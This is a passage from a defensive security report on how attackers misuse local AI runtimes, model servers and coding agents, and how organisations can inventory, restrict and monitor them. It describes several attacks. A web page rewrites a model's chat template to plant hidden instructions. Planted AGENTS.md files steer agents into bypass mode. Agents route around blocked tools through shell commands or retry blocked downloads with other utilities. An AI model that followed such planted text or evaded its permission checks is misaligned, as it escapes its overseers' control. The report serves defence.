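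It is also unclear how much of what silver.inc sold came from exposed servers. An Ollama server running an open model can't provide access to commercial models, so that access probably came from open gateways or stolen keys. The 35,000 sessions also did not all belong to this operation. By late January, 60% of the attack traffic came from a group looking for MCP servers, which Cohen and Fogel consider separate. That group may have wanted more than free computing, since an MCP server can give access to files, databases or a command shell.

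### ShadowRay: a job scheduler that ran the attackers' code

Ray, an open-source framework from Anyscale, is designed to run code sent over the network. It spreads AI work over a group of machines called a cluster. A developer submits a job, which can be any program, and Ray's scheduler assigns it to machines. The job interface had no login, so anyone who could reach it could run code on the cluster.

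Attackers hijacked Ray clusters this way from September 2023 to March 2024, according to TechRadar's *Ray clusters hijacked and turned into crypto miners by shadowy new botnet*. The security company Oligo named that campaign ShadowRay. *ShadowRay 2.0* (Lumelsky and Elbaz, 2025) describes a second campaign, which the two Oligo researchers found in November 2025 and which may have begun in September 2024. They attribute it to different attackers, who used the name IronErn440.

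IronErn440 first sent Ray servers a small job that made each one contact an outside address, which showed the attackers which servers would run their code. Later jobs counted the cluster's processors and graphics cards, and when a script failed, the attackers could read the error in Ray's job log and fix the script. To spread the malware, a job requested the list of working machines from Ray and had the scheduler place a copy on each. Intruders normally need stolen passwords or another flaw to move between machines, but Ray's scheduler distributed the attackers' code as it would any other job.

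The attackers then installed cryptocurrency miners. They limited the miners to about 60% of a machine's capacity and gave them names that resembled ordinary system processes. Ray's dashboard showed the graphics cards as idle while a miner was using them. One cluster had more than a thousand machines and would have cost over $3 million a year at on-demand prices. The attackers also took database passwords, and one server gave access to 240 gigabytes of compressed source code, models and datasets.

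Lumelsky and Elbaz call the campaign self-propagating because captured clusters searched for other Ray servers and sent them the test job. But they also report that the attackers received the results and then sent the full malware, so the campaign might not have spread without them. The attackers recovered quickly from takedowns. On 5 November GitLab removed the account that hosted their scripts, and by 10 November they were using GitHub. When GitHub blocked their account a week later, they had a new one within two hours.

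#### Why there is no patch

CVE, the public catalogue of software flaws, lists the missing login as CVE-2023-48022, but Ray's developers dispute that it is a flaw. They say Ray belongs in a "strictly-controlled network environment" and that users have to provide the security around it. Google reasoned similarly about Gemini Nano, but its rule concerns attackers who can already run code on the computer. An attacker who finds an open Ray server may have had no access beforehand, and a login would have stopped many of these attacks.

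Because the developers released no specific fix, an administrator who installs every update can still have an open cluster. Oligo found a few thousand exposed Ray servers at the time of the first campaign and more than 200,000 in November 2025. Some of the later ones were honeypots, so the number of real clusters at risk probably grew by less. The security company TXOne Networks reports that the operators of three established botnets, RondoDox, MooBot and KmsdBot, have added the flaw to their automated attacks.

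### NemoClaw: a web page that could rewrite the model

The Ray attackers needed a server they could reach from the internet, but Itach and Luz showed in the laboratory that a website could reach an Ollama server on a developer's computer, even behind a router. They found the weakness in NemoClaw, which NVIDIA released in March 2026 as a safer way to run the AI agent OpenClaw. NemoClaw keeps the agent in a sandbox that limits its access to files, programs and network connections. The agent's model can run outside the sandbox, in Ollama on the same computer.

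The sandbox runs in a container, which can't reach the computer's loopback address, so NemoClaw exposed Ollama by starting it on 0.0.0.0. The installation message still read "Using Ollama on localhost:11434", so most users would think only their own computer could connect.

To keep unauthorized websites out, Ollama compares the site a request comes from with a list of permitted sites and rejects requests addressed to an unfamiliar host name. But it skips the host-name check whenever it listens beyond the loopback address, as it did under NemoClaw.

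Itach and Luz got past the remaining check with DNS rebinding, a technique that is more than a decade old. Browsers keep websites apart by domain name, but the owner of a domain decides which machine it leads to. If the owner redirects the domain to the visitor's computer after the page loads, the browser still treats the page and that computer as one site. The page could then use Ollama's whole interface. Devices on the same network could connect to Ollama directly.

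#### Why the change persists

The researchers first considered adding hidden standing instructions to the model, but the ones OpenClaw sends would have overridden them. Instead, they changed the chat template to add a sentence to whatever instructions the agent sent.

Ollama stores the template with the model, so an altered template remains when a user starts a new chat. Rebuilding the sandbox doesn't remove it either, because the model is outside the sandbox.

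The change is hard to notice because the agent never receives the text that the template assembles, and the model's name, size and listed capabilities look the same as before. SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia NemoClaw flaw let attackers poison the model* (2026) quotes Luz as saying that the change sits "one layer beneath anything a guardrail or an operator can see", which is slightly too strong because an owner can read the template through the same function that the web page used. An owner could also compare it with a saved copy of the original, but few people who install a local model are likely to do that.

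In the demonstration, the researchers asked the agent the same question before and after the attack. The later answer contained a marker they had planted, showing that the model had followed the hidden sentence. Itach and Luz also warn that an attacker could make the agent write insecure code or send out files, but they didn't demonstrate either. The sandbox would limit what the agent could do to the developer's computer, but it would help less if the agent had permission to change a company's source code or use its cloud accounts.

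#### The CVE number and the affected versions

The flaw's CVE number is CVE-2026-65105. OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-65105* (2026) reproduces the official record, which NVIDIA reserved on 21 July and published on the evening of 25 August, the day Oasis disclosed the flaw. Network Security Magazine's *A Malicious Webpage Could Poison Your Local AI Model Behind NVIDIA NemoClaw* (2026) wrongly states that the flaw had no CVE number, possibly because the article relied on information from before the record appeared.

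The record describes a smaller problem than Itach and Luz demonstrated. NVIDIA rated the flaw 8.1 out of 10 and described an attacker on the same local network who could read information or stop the service. It rated the effect on integrity, which covers unauthorised changes to data, as "none", although the demonstration changed the model. A security team that reads only this record would not learn that it may need to check its models as well as its software.

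It is also unclear which versions are affected. According to eSecurity Planet's *NVIDIA Patches High-Severity NemoClaw Flaw After Model-Poisoning Demo* (2026), NVIDIA lists Linux versions up to and including 0.0.25 as vulnerable but also gives 0.0.25 as the version with the fix. The article advises administrators to confirm that their copy contains the change numbered `f06796ff3`. Network Security Magazine lists version 0.0.34 on Windows as affected and says that version 0.0.35 fixes macOS and Linux. The safest course on any system is to check which address Ollama is listening on. Neither the magazine nor the CVE record reports any attack on real users.

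Updating NemoClaw may not repair a model that someone has already altered, because Ollama stores the template. An owner who suspects tampering would have to restore the template or replace the model.

### Whether an outsider can live off the land

Most attackers who live off the land already have a foothold in the system, but the attackers in these cases started outside, and some never went further than the model server. Barr-Smith and colleagues' wider definition still includes them because it covers any legitimate program that an attacker uses to do harm. But a stranger who only sends prompts to an open Ollama server is doing something closer to stealing computing power than to breaking into a system.

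The second ShadowRay campaign fits better, at least in its early stages, when the attackers used Ray's own functions to get in, learn about the cluster and spread through it. But the miner they installed was ordinary malware, and 28 of 65 security products on VirusTotal recognised the version used in the campaign's second phase. NemoClaw is the closest match, because the web page changed the model using only the functions Ollama provides for changing models and left no malicious program on the disk.

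Bleeding Llama, an Ollama flaw that the security company Cyera disclosed on 5 May 2026, was an ordinary bug rather than a misused feature, so exploiting it doesn't count as living off the land. According to NewMaxx (2026), a mistake in the code that loads GGUF files let strangers read parts of the server's memory that could hold keys, system prompts and other users' conversations. Version 0.17.1 fixed it. Cyera estimated that about 300,000 Ollama servers were open to the internet, more than SentinelLABS counted over 293 days using a different method. Some of the servers in Cyera's estimate may not have been running a vulnerable version.

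Ollama fixed CVE-2026-7482 in version 0.17.1, released on 25 February, but NewMaxx reports that the release notes didn't identify the version as a security update. The flaw didn't receive its CVE number until 28 April, so for two months many server owners had no particular reason to update.

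## Finding and restricting models and AI tools in an organisation

Most of the AI software in these cases reached people's computers without a central decision. Chrome downloads Gemini Nano automatically, and employees often install Ollama or a coding agent themselves. Fleshman and Lucas advise organisations to keep an inventory of the models on their computers and decide whether to enable each one, as they would for PowerShell.

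### Taking inventory

The inventory should cover runtimes, coding agents, browser features and model servers as well as models. It should record which computer each item is on, who installed it and who uses it now. The organisation can remove items that nobody uses, which is easier than restricting them. Entries for coding agents should include their plugins and MCP servers, because these can run code too.

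Software-management tools list most installed programs, but they may miss a runtime unpacked into a folder or an agent installed through npm. A script can search each computer for the folders these programs create, such as `.ollama`, `.claude` and `.codex` in the user's home folder. It can also check whether a program is listening on port 11434, Ollama's default.

Model files are large and often have recognisable names. Splunk's *LLM Model File Creation* searches records of new files on Windows computers for names that end in .gguf or .safetensors, or that contain "modelfile", the term for Ollama's recipe for a custom model. It also matches the library files of ggml, the code that does the calculations in llama.cpp and several other runtimes. Splunk supplies the search switched off, and a match creates no alert by default even after an administrator turns it on. That seems sensible, because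 developers and researchers create such files in their normal work, so a match is better treated as an addition to the inventory than as a sign of an attack.

The search has several gaps:

- It records files as they appear, so it can't find a model that was there before logging began.
- It doesn't match ONNX or pickle files, which includes the formats in hxr1's demonstration and in most of the malicious uploads to Hugging Face.
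- It goes by name, so a renamed file escapes it.
- It covers Windows only, while many developers use Macs or Linux.

Searching for models by file name can miss them even when nobody is hiding them. Ollama stores downloaded weights under names made from their hashes, without the .gguf ending. Splunk's search should therefore detect the installation of Ollama, which includes ggml libraries, but may miss the models the user downloads afterwards. Chrome's copy of Gemini Nano, in a folder called `OptGuideOnDeviceModel`, doesn't have one of the listed endings either.

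A second search of the disk can fill some of these gaps. Every GGUF file begins with the letters GGUF, whatever its name, so a script that reads the first bytes of each large file will find renamed models and Ollama's copies. The script can then hash each file it finds and compare the result with a list of approved models. Small models are harder to find this way because a minimum file size low enough to include them also includes many ordinary files.

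### Chrome's four policies

Administrators can use Chrome's enterprise policies to apply settings to many computers at once. Fleshman and Lucas tested four of these policies against two ways of reaching Gemini Nano, through Chrome's debugging interface and through an ordinary web page that a script opens on the same computer.

| Policy and value | Stops the debugging route | Stops the web-page route | Cost to legitimate users |
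|---|---|---|---|
| `BuiltInAIAPIsEnabled`, false | Yes | Yes | Web applications that use the built-in AI stop working |
| `GenAILocalFoundationalModelSettings`, 1 | Yes | Yes | Chrome deletes the model and loses its on-device AI features |
| `RemoteDebuggingAllowed`, false | Yes | No | Automated browser tests that use the debugging interface fail |
| `DeveloperToolsAvailability`, 2 | Yes | No | Developers lose Chrome's tools for inspecting web pages |

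None of the four is on by default. `BuiltInAIAPIsEnabled` makes Chrome report the model as unavailable, even in a new profile. `GenAILocalFoundationalModelSettings` deletes the model, which frees a few gigabytes of disk space. On a computer where nobody uses the AI features, an administrator could reasonably apply both.

The two debugging policies do little to protect the model, because a script can still reach it through a web page. Disabling `RemoteDebuggingAllowed` may still be worthwhile for office staff, because criminals have used the debugging interface to steal cookies. It would quickly disrupt the work of developers who test websites automatically.

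These policies apply to Chrome only. A company that also allows Edge or another browser with a built-in model has to make the same decision there.

### Coding agents

The Nx malware started coding agents in permission-bypass mode, and the AGENTS.md file in the Downloads folder contained an instruction to do the same with Codex. Administrators can forbid the mode in the main coding agents. The rule has to be stored where the user can't change it, because malware running as the user can edit the same files.

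| Agent | Setting that restricts bypass mode | What else to check |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | `permissions.disableBypassPermissionsMode`, "disable" | Whether to forbid auto mode too |
| Codex | `allowed_approval_policies` and `allowed_sandbox_modes`, without "never" and "danger-full-access" | Whether each computer has its own copy of the rules |
| Gemini CLI | `security.disableYoloMode`, true | Whether users can load a different settings file |
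| Antigravity | Terminal auto-execution mode, "Require review" or "Proceed in sandbox" | Whether the company still has the default, "Always proceed" |

#### Claude Code

Anthropic calls a company's rules for Claude Code managed settings. With a few exceptions, they override developer and project settings. An administrator can send them from Anthropic's servers, through device-management software, or as a file in a system folder. Windows also has a registry location for them that users can change, and Anthropic advises treating it only as a convenience. When Claude Code runs in Linux inside Windows, it doesn't read the Windows rules unless the administrator turns on `wslInheritsWindowsSettings`.

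If a company delivers rules by more than one of these routes, Claude Code by default applies the highest-ranked set and ignores most of the others without warning. Anthropic recommends running `/status` on one machine to see which rules are in force before sending them to other machines.

Even when bypass mode is forbidden, the agent can run commands that no person has approved. In recent versions, sessions in a terminal or in VS Code start in auto mode, in which a second model, rather than the developer, reviews the agent's actions. By default it blocks some obvious dangers, such as downloading code and running it immediately, but Anthropic warns that auto mode "does not guarantee safety". Administrators can turn it off with `permissions.disableAutoMode`.

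Whether a company should turn off auto mode, in which a second model reviews commands, depends on which risk worries it more. Developers who have to approve dozens of commands a day may stop reading them, in which case the second model is probably the better reviewer. But a script can also start Claude Code with nobody present, as in the Nx attack. Recent versions then start in manual mode by default and deny any action that needs approval, but an attacker's script could choose auto mode if the company has left it on.

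#### Codex

OpenAI's *Managed configuration* distinguishes requirements, which users can't override, from managed defaults, which they can change during a session. Only requirements protect against a careless user or a planted instruction.

As of June 2026, companies with a business subscription could have Codex fetch its requirements from OpenAI's servers. If Codex couldn't reach the servers and had no valid saved copy, it ran without those requirements. A company can guard against this by also putting them in a system file on each computer, which is `/etc/codex/requirements.toml` on Macs and Linux.

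Codex also accepts a list of approved MCP servers and disables any server whose name and command or address don't match an entry. Such a list would probably have kept Codex from starting the fake server that the Downloads attack added to its settings, though Codex would still have followed the planted text.

#### Gemini CLI and Antigravity

*An important update* (Lyalin and Mullen, 2026) announced that Google's Gemini CLI would stop serving consumer accounts on 18 June but continue for companies with a licence and for paid API keys. An inventory may therefore turn up copies that still work. It is unclear whether those customers have received a fix for Plugin4Shell, the flaw that let a repository's owner deliver unreviewed plugin code.

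An administrator can forbid Gemini CLI's bypass mode in a system settings file, which overrides the user's settings. But Google's *Gemini CLI for the enterprise* says that a user could make the program read a different file, and suggests a wrapper script that makes this harder. Google's *Enterprise Admin Controls* recommends setting rules in Google's management console instead, because users can't override those rules on their own computers.

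The company-wide default in Antigravity, the successor, lets agents run terminal commands without asking and with the sandbox off, according to Google's *Configure AI developer tools settings*. The same page recommends requiring review or using the sandbox. However, Google's tutorial *Hands-on with Antigravity CLI* shows a copy of the program that requests review, so an administrator should check which settings developers actually have as soon as the company adopts it. Google also says that its controls work only on a "best-effort basis" in some editors, which can add MCP tools of their own.

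#### Files, commands and sandboxes

Administrators can also forbid an agent to read particular files, such as login keys and the .env files where developers keep passwords. In Claude Code, these deny rules apply in every mode, including bypass mode. Another setting, `permissions.blockWritesOutsideWorkingDirectories`, stops Claude Code's editing tools from changing its own settings files. Forever Security's researchers redirected Claude Code's requests by changing those files.

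An agent can often get around a restriction on one of its tools by running a shell command that does the same job. If an administrator blocks Claude Code's tool for fetching web pages but allows shell commands, the agent can still fetch the page with the command-line program curl. Codex has a similar gap on Windows, where a ban on reading a file applies to its own file tools but not to programs it starts in the shell.

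A sandbox closes much of this gap because the operating system enforces its limits on every command the agent runs inside it. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex has no network access by default on a developer's computer and can write only in the current project. Claude Code's sandbox can limit connections to a list of approved sites. But by default, Claude Code may retry a blocked command outside the sandbox if a person or a rule approves it, so a company that relies on the sandbox should turn on its strict mode.

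Developers usually want bypass mode for long unattended jobs. Anthropic advises using it only in containers or virtual machines without internet access, so an organisation could forbid it on laptops and provide isolated machines for those jobs. Each isolated machine should hold a copy of the project and nothing else of value.

#### Credentials and updates

Malware that copies an agent's login can send requests from its own program, where none of these settings apply. The remaining protection is to limit what a stolen credential gives access to and for how long. Thoughtworks, a software consultancy, recommends short-lived credentials with narrow permissions, and separate access for everyday development and for production, the systems that customers use. The long-lived GitHub tokens stolen in the Nx attack show why short lifetimes matter, and UNC6426's cloud intrusion shows why narrow permissions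 do.

Thoughtworks also recommends pinning tools to proven versions and waiting a short time before installing new ones. The tampered Claude Code extension and the malicious Nx versions were each available for less than a day, so a one-day delay would have avoided both. But waiting also delays security fixes, so Thoughtworks advises a faster route for urgent patches. That route works only if somebody recognises that a patch is urgent, and Ollama's unlabelled fix for Bleeding Llama would have been easy to miss.

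### Inference servers

A model server that only one computer uses should listen on the loopback address. The administrator should confirm this in the operating system's list of open ports, because an installer can misreport the address, as NemoClaw's did. Listening on the loopback address also keeps Ollama's host-name check against DNS rebinding active.

If other computers need the model, the server needs a login. vLLM can check a key, but all users then share the same one. A company can instead put a reverse proxy in front of the server to check who sent each request before passing it on. The proxy can accept prompts and reject requests to install, alter or delete a model. Ordinary users can still use the model, but an attacker with one employee's password couldn't replace the chat template for everyone.

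Network separation limits the damage if the login fails or the software has a flaw. A firewall should let only the proxy connect to the server and block the server from connecting to the internet. A cryptocurrency miner on the server then couldn't report its results, and an intruder couldn't download an uncensored model to it. Network separation matters more than updates for Ray, whose developers expect users to provide the security around it. Other servers still need prompt patching, because an employee's infected laptop may be able to reach them through the proxy.

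### Approving model files

Scanners miss many malicious models, so a company shouldn't let each employee download models and rely on a scan. One person or team can fetch models from a short list of publishers, inspect them on an isolated machine and put them in an internal store for everyone else to download. The inspection should cover the chat template as well as the weights. The store should exclude pickle files unless there is no alternative.

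The store should pin each model to an exact version by recording its hash, because a publisher can change a file without changing its name, as Mir2k did.

The team can also sign each approved model so that the server can detect later changes. Administrators have to configure the server to check the signature every time it loads the file. Otherwise, an intruder could alter the server's copy and leave the signed one in the store intact. A valid signature shows only that the file is the one the team approved, and the team may have missed a problem in it.

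### An example

Suppose a firm has 150 office staff, 30 developers and one server that runs Ollama for an internal chat assistant. The firm takes an inventory and finds Gemini Nano on 90 office laptops and LM Studio, a desktop runtime, on four. The developers use three different coding agents. The server listens on all its network addresses and requires no login. It holds six models, one of them uncensored.

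The firm secures the server first, because anyone on the office network could change its models. It puts the server behind a proxy with a login, blocks its internet access and deletes the models that nobody uses. It also deletes the uncensored model, because the assistant doesn't need it.

None of the office staff use a web application that needs Gemini Nano, so deleting it has little effect on them. LM Studio is harder to remove because two of its four users work in the legal department and sensibly chose it to summarise contracts without sending them to an outside company. If the firm just removed the program, they might paste the contracts into a public chatbot. The firm instead moves these two users to the server, after checking that its model summarises contracts well enough. It also gives office laptops an allowlist of programs, which is practical because office staff seldom need new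 ones.

An allowlist would not work for the developers, who build and run new programs every day. The firm chooses one coding agent so that it has one set of rules to maintain, and forbids bypass mode on laptops. Developers keep Chrome's debugging interface because their tests depend on it. Two of them are building a website that uses Gemini Nano, so they keep the model, and the firm removes it for the other 28.

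| Group | Remove | Allow | Confine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office staff | Gemini Nano, LM Studio | The chat assistant on the firm's server | All programs, to an allowlist |
| Developers | Two of the three agents; Gemini Nano, except for two people | One agent with managed settings; local models from the firm's store | Unattended agent jobs, to isolated machines without production credentials |
| Model server | Unused and uncensored models | Prompts from people who have logged in | The machine, to its own part of the network without internet access |

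The firm now has one server that it can monitor and repair instead of four unmanaged laptops. The server is now a more attractive target because the contracts pass through it, so the firm should store as little of the contracts' content there as the assistant allows.

### What the restrictions cost

Sandboxes without network access break ordinary tasks, such as installing a software package. A company can run an internal copy of the packages its developers need, but somebody has to maintain it. Software updates can also make rules out of date. Anthropic changed Claude Code's default starting mode, so if a company tested its settings on an older version and relied on the default, Claude Code would now behave differently. Administrators should repeat their checks after major updates.

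If a company strictly bans AI tools, people who find them useful may keep using them on a personal account or their own phone. The company then has no inventory entry or logs for that use, and its data may go to a provider with which it has no contract. A quick, predictable approval process does more to prevent this than a longer list of banned programs. Staff should also not be punished for reporting a tool they have already installed, or the inventory will include only the tools that searches find.

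An attacker who already has access to a system can bring a model along even if the company has removed the ones installed there. The allowlist on the office laptops in the example would block an unfamiliar runtime, but a developer's laptop runs Python and other software that could load a model. An intruder can also do much of the searching without a model. Deleting Gemini Nano is therefore easy but only modestly useful, and a company short of time should first close its exposed servers and restrict its coding agents.

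## Detecting misuse from logs and endpoint records

Organisations that restrict AI software still leave some in place because people need it, such as Ollama on a server or a coding agent on developers' laptops. They have to detect intruders who use it, which depends on having recorded the right events beforehand and on analysts being able to tell an intruder from a colleague.

### What a computer can record

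EDR software can record most of what programs do on a computer. So can Sysmon, a free Microsoft tool that writes to the Windows event log. Four kinds of record matter here:

- Process starts, with the user, the full command line and the parent, which is the program that started the new one.
- Files that a program creates, changes or deletes. Reads are so frequent that organisations often record them only for sensitive folders.
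- Libraries that a program loads.
- Network connections. Connections over the loopback address never leave the machine, so administrators should check that their software records them too.

These records don't include prompts, answers or tool calls, because the operating system handles a prompt only as data passing between two programs. That content is recorded only if the runtime or the agent harness writes its own log.

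Hernández and Lo Prete (2026), of the security company Sysdig, compared the two kinds of record in *AI coding agents are running on your machines*. They captured the system calls, the requests that programs make to the operating system, of Claude Code, Gemini CLI and Codex. In one session the agent went through its loop five times in ten seconds, each time starting a shell that ran one command and exited. The developer received a single answer, while the system-call record contained 64 program starts.

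A search of these records for a process called "gemini" can miss the Gemini CLI agent, because it runs inside Node.js, a general-purpose program that also runs much other software. Hernández and Lo Prete had to identify each agent by where it was installed and which processes had started which.

### What each kind of attack leaves behind

The table lists the records most likely to stand out in each case. For the laboratory cases, these are the records a real attack of the same design should leave.

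| Case | Records that may stand out | What looks like normal use |
|---|---|---|
| Script that uses the victim's Ollama (laboratory) | A script connects to port 11434, creates a startup service and deletes many files | The search for installed runtimes and models |
| Malware directed through ONNX Runtime (laboratory) | An unfamiliar program loads the library and a model of several gigabytes | The Microsoft-signed library |
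| Gemini Nano as an assistant (laboratory) | A script starts Chrome with a separate profile | Reading files and prompting the model |
| Nx (in the wild) | An installation script starts a coding agent in permission-bypass mode | The agent's search of the disk and the upload to GitHub |
| Planted AGENTS.md (one file in the wild, full attacks in the laboratory) | An agent working in Downloads changes its own settings | Reading the instruction file |
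| Poisoned GGUF models (in the wild, no confirmed infection) | PowerShell extracts a program from a model file, or downloads a script in a hidden window | Loading the model and answering questions |
| Open inference servers (in the wild) | Requests from unfamiliar addresses, new or altered models, miners | A single prompt |

Inference is the hardest part to detect in these cases. Fleshman and Lucas note that an intruder who only has Gemini Nano assess documents produces nothing except file reads and model calls. The number of reads might still be useful for detection. A prompt took 1.4 to 3.7 seconds on their laptop, so a script working through thousands of documents would read files steadily for hours. Backup programs and search indexers also read thousands of files, so a rule would have to exempt them.

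The victim's machine may have almost no useful record of someone using a stolen agent login on another computer, because only the provider can log that use. The same may be true of an attack like the one on NemoClaw, which ran in the developer's ordinary browser. In such an attack, process records would contain nothing unusual, and network records would contain at most a browser connecting to Ollama, which some chat programs also do.

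### Signals for the browser's model

Process lineage is one of three groups of signals that Fleshman and Lucas propose for detecting the Gemini Nano technique. People normally open Chrome from a shortcut, but in the experiment PowerShell or Python started it, with its own profile folder and often without a visible window. The records therefore show a script interpreter as Chrome's parent process and a `--user-data-dir` option that points to an unusual folder. An option that turns on remote debugging strengthens the evidence of misuse, but a rule that requires it would miss the web-page route, which doesn't use it.

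On the web-page route, the script runs a small web server on the loopback address, and Chrome connects to it shortly after starting. Defenders can therefore look for a script that listens for connections and receives one from a browser it has just started.

If Chrome's model folder, `OptGuideOnDeviceModel`, or its settings file, `Local State`, appears in a profile that never downloaded the model, someone probably copied it there. Chrome creates `Local State` in every new data folder, so a detection rule for that file should match only when another program wrote it.

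Fleshman and Lucas did not validate any of these signals on logs from a working organisation, so nobody knows how often they occur innocently. On some machines they probably occur every day, because Puppeteer and Playwright, popular tools for testing websites, also control Chrome from a script through the debugging interface. The same sequence would be unusual in an accounts department. An organisation can find its own rate by running the rule over a few months of stored records before letting it raise alerts.

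### Signals for coding agents

Hernández and Lo Prete wrote four detection rules for Claude Code, Gemini CLI and Codex:

1. Someone installs a coding agent.
2. A program outside the agent's own family of processes opens the agent's settings folder.
3. An agent reads sensitive files.
4. Someone starts an agent with an option that turns off its safety checks.

The rule for settings folders should detect malware such as Aoki when it copies an agent's login from those folders, which any program running as the same user can read. The rule for start options would have matched the Nx script. Hernández and Lo Prete value this second rule because it raises an alert before the agent runs any commands. An analyst still needs time to react, and the Nx script had already begun stealing tokens with ordinary code by the time this rule would have raised an alert.

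A rule that searches command lines for `dangerously-skip-permissions`, without leading hyphens, finds both the `--dangerously-skip-permissions` option in the Nx script and the `--allow-dangerously-skip-permissions` option in sessions that the security company Elastic examined. A search for `--dangerously-skip-permissions` misses the second option. A user can also turn on a bypass mode in an agent's settings, and then the command line has no such option, so defenders should check the settings files as well.

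The process that starts a coding agent is probably a better signal for attacks like Nx than the bypass-mode option alone. Developers start agents from a terminal or an editor, but in the Nx attack, according to Okta, an installation script started them. A software package seldom has a good reason to start a coding agent during installation, so a rule that detects this should produce few false alarms, even at a company whose developers use bypass mode daily.

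No such sequence occurs when an agent obeys a planted AGENTS.md, because the developer starts the agent in the normal way. The first useful record may show the agent changing its own settings file, or starting a second agent in permission-bypass mode, as the planted text told Codex to do. Developers sometimes ask an agent to add a tool server to its settings, so a settings change can wait for an analyst to check during the day.

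#### A case that the records did not settle

In July 2026 Elastic investigated a Mac on which Claude Code was running with its bypass option. Shells started by Claude Code logged in to an application at a free tunnel service's address. Such services make a program on a laptop reachable from the internet. The shells fetched spending figures, opened another tunnel through Cloudflare, and installed LaunchAgents, files that make macOS relaunch a program after a restart. The command line contained a username and password, and the script requested the login page repeatedly until it got a response, much as malware contacts its command-and-control (C2) server.

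This evidence is also consistent with a user having Claude publish their own dashboard and then checking that it worked. Elastic did not decide between the two explanations. It advises analysts not to close such alerts just because the parent process is a trusted agent, and to record both explanations if the evidence supports both. Even if the user meant no harm, the session exposed an internal application to the internet, which a company would want to know.

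### How false alarms swamp a good rule

Suppose a company has 10,000 machines and an intruder has compromised one of them. A detection rule catches 90% of compromises and fires on 1% of clean machines. That sounds accurate, but the rule fires on about 100 clean machines, and on average on 0.9 compromised ones. Its precision, the share of alerts that are real, is

0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 100) ≈ 0.9%.

An analyst looking for the intruder would have to investigate about a hundred machines, and one time in ten the intruder would not be on any of them.

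Catching more compromises would hardly improve the rule's precision, which would still be only about 1% if it caught every one. Reducing false alarms improves precision much more, as the table shows.

| Clean machines on which the rule fires | False alerts | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | about 100 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | about 10 | 8% |
| 0.02% | about 2 | 31% |

Requiring two signals at once can reduce false alarms. If two rules each fired independently on 1% of clean machines, both would fire on only 0.01%, or one in 10,000. The signals in these cases are not independent, however. A developer who tests websites would trigger both the rule for a browser started by a script and the rule for a local listener, because one test program causes both.

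False alarms are also concentrated on certain machines. Suppose 1,000 of the 10,000 machines belong to developers, and the rule fires on 10% of those but only 0.02% of the rest. The company still gets about 100 false alerts. If the compromised machine belongs to an accountant, it is one of about three alerts outside the developer group, and an analyst could quickly check all three. If it belongs to a developer, it is one of about a hundred. The company should treat the two groups separately, because the same rule can be useful for office staff and nearly useless for developers.

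The example makes the rule look better than it would in routine use, because it assumes that a compromise is present. If the rule runs every day, even the strict version produces two false alerts a day, so a company with one brief intrusion a year would get about 700 false alerts for a single real one.

### Why developers' machines are hard

Coding agents now do many of the things that security software is meant to stop. Sophos' *When AI agents look like attackers* (2026) covers seven days of records from Windows machines in June 2026. Counted by machine, rules against credential theft accounted for 56.2% of the cases in which Sophos' software blocked something an agent had started, and rules against suspicious ways of running programs accounted for another 28.8%.

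Sophos gives examples that it considers probably harmless. Claude Code used a browser-control add-on that decrypted the browser's saved login data through PowerShell. Codex tried to download a Python installer from Python's official site with a Windows certificate utility, which intruders often use for downloads. When Sophos' software blocked this, Codex tried several variations and then switched to another Windows tool that intruders use. Analysts used to treat such repeated attempts as a sign that a person was at the keyboard.

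These figures can't give a false-alarm rate, because Sophos does not report how many machines ran agents without triggering anything, and they cover only one week and one company's customers. They are still good evidence of the problem, since the rules existed before the agents and the agents triggered them during ordinary work. Elastic reports something similar on Macs, where Claude Code reads its own login token from the system's password store. An alert for this looks like a sign of theft, although Anthropic documents the behaviour as normal.

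Exempting everything that a known coding agent starts would have hidden most of what the agents did in the Nx attack. Sophos prefers to adjust some detection rules and leave others as they are, because it considers decrypting saved passwords risky whoever started it. A company can also allow unattended agents only on isolated machines, which makes the use of a bypass option on a laptop rare and therefore a much better sign of misuse.

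### Logging prompts and answers

Oesch and colleagues propose a "prompt firewall", a program between users and the model that records each request and blocks suspicious ones. The log would hold prompts, responses, user IDs, timestamps and session details. They also suggest filtering the model's answers and raising an alert when someone requests an unusual amount of code, asks about the layout of the system, or uses the model at odd hours.

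Such a log would be valuable in an investigation because the Oak Ridge script had to describe in words the functions it used to find and delete training files. Those descriptions would all appear under one user within a short time. The firewall could work on a shared model server, where a proxy already handles every request. It is easier to bypass on a laptop, where any program can connect to Ollama directly unless the administrator makes the firewall the only way in.

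Blocking generated code that uses PowerShell is less practical. It would disrupt administrators, who often ask models for PowerShell scripts, and it would have missed the malicious functions in the Oak Ridge test, which were in Python. The researchers also suggest letting users turn off code generation when they don't need it. This would disrupt less legitimate work, though a model may still write code when asked.

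Splunk's researchers collected Ollama's own logs while running PromptLock in a laboratory. They found 57 events in which several models were requested or downloaded, 55 unusual starts of the server and 90 signs of poor performance. Splunk treats these as patterns of an attack but also lists innocent causes, such as automated updates and too little memory. Its test machine was too slow for the model, which probably explains at least some of the poor performance. None of the three patterns depends on the content of the prompts, so they are weak evidence of misuse.

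#### Agents' own logs

A coding agent's session log can contain the user's request, the model's replies and the tool calls the harness carried out. After an attack with a planted AGENTS.md, the log could link the file's text to the settings change, which process records can't do. In NVIDIA's demonstration, the agent's summary left out the planted change, so an analyst should rely on the recorded tool calls instead.

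Session logs are stored in the user's home folder, where malware running as that user can read, alter or delete them. They also cover only what passes through the agent, so they omit requests that malware sends with a stolen login and anything an intruder does through their own harness around Gemini Nano. System records fill part of this gap because the agent doesn't write them, so Hernández and Lo Prete recommend monitoring at that level.

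#### Privacy and volume

Employees type confidential information into models, and some choose a local model because nobody else can read what they write. A central log of every prompt would remove that privacy and gather the company's contracts, complaints and personnel matters in one place, making the log a valuable target for intruders. Process records pose a similar but smaller risk, since a command line can contain a password, as the Elastic case shows. In many countries employers must also inform staff about monitoring, and in some they must consult staff representatives first.

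A reasonable compromise is to keep the user, time, model and length of every request, and to store the text only briefly, with access limited to a few people. For coding agents, keeping the tool calls may be enough. Once the text is deleted, though, an intruder's 50 short requests look much like a legitimate user's.

The volume of records is a more practical objection. If each answer involved 64 program starts, as in the session that Hernández and Lo Prete captured, a developer who received 100 answers a day would generate 6,400 records daily. A thousand such developers would generate 6.4 million, before counting files and connections. An organisation can store less by keeping full detail for a few weeks and only the unusual events for longer.

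### The 2024 guidance

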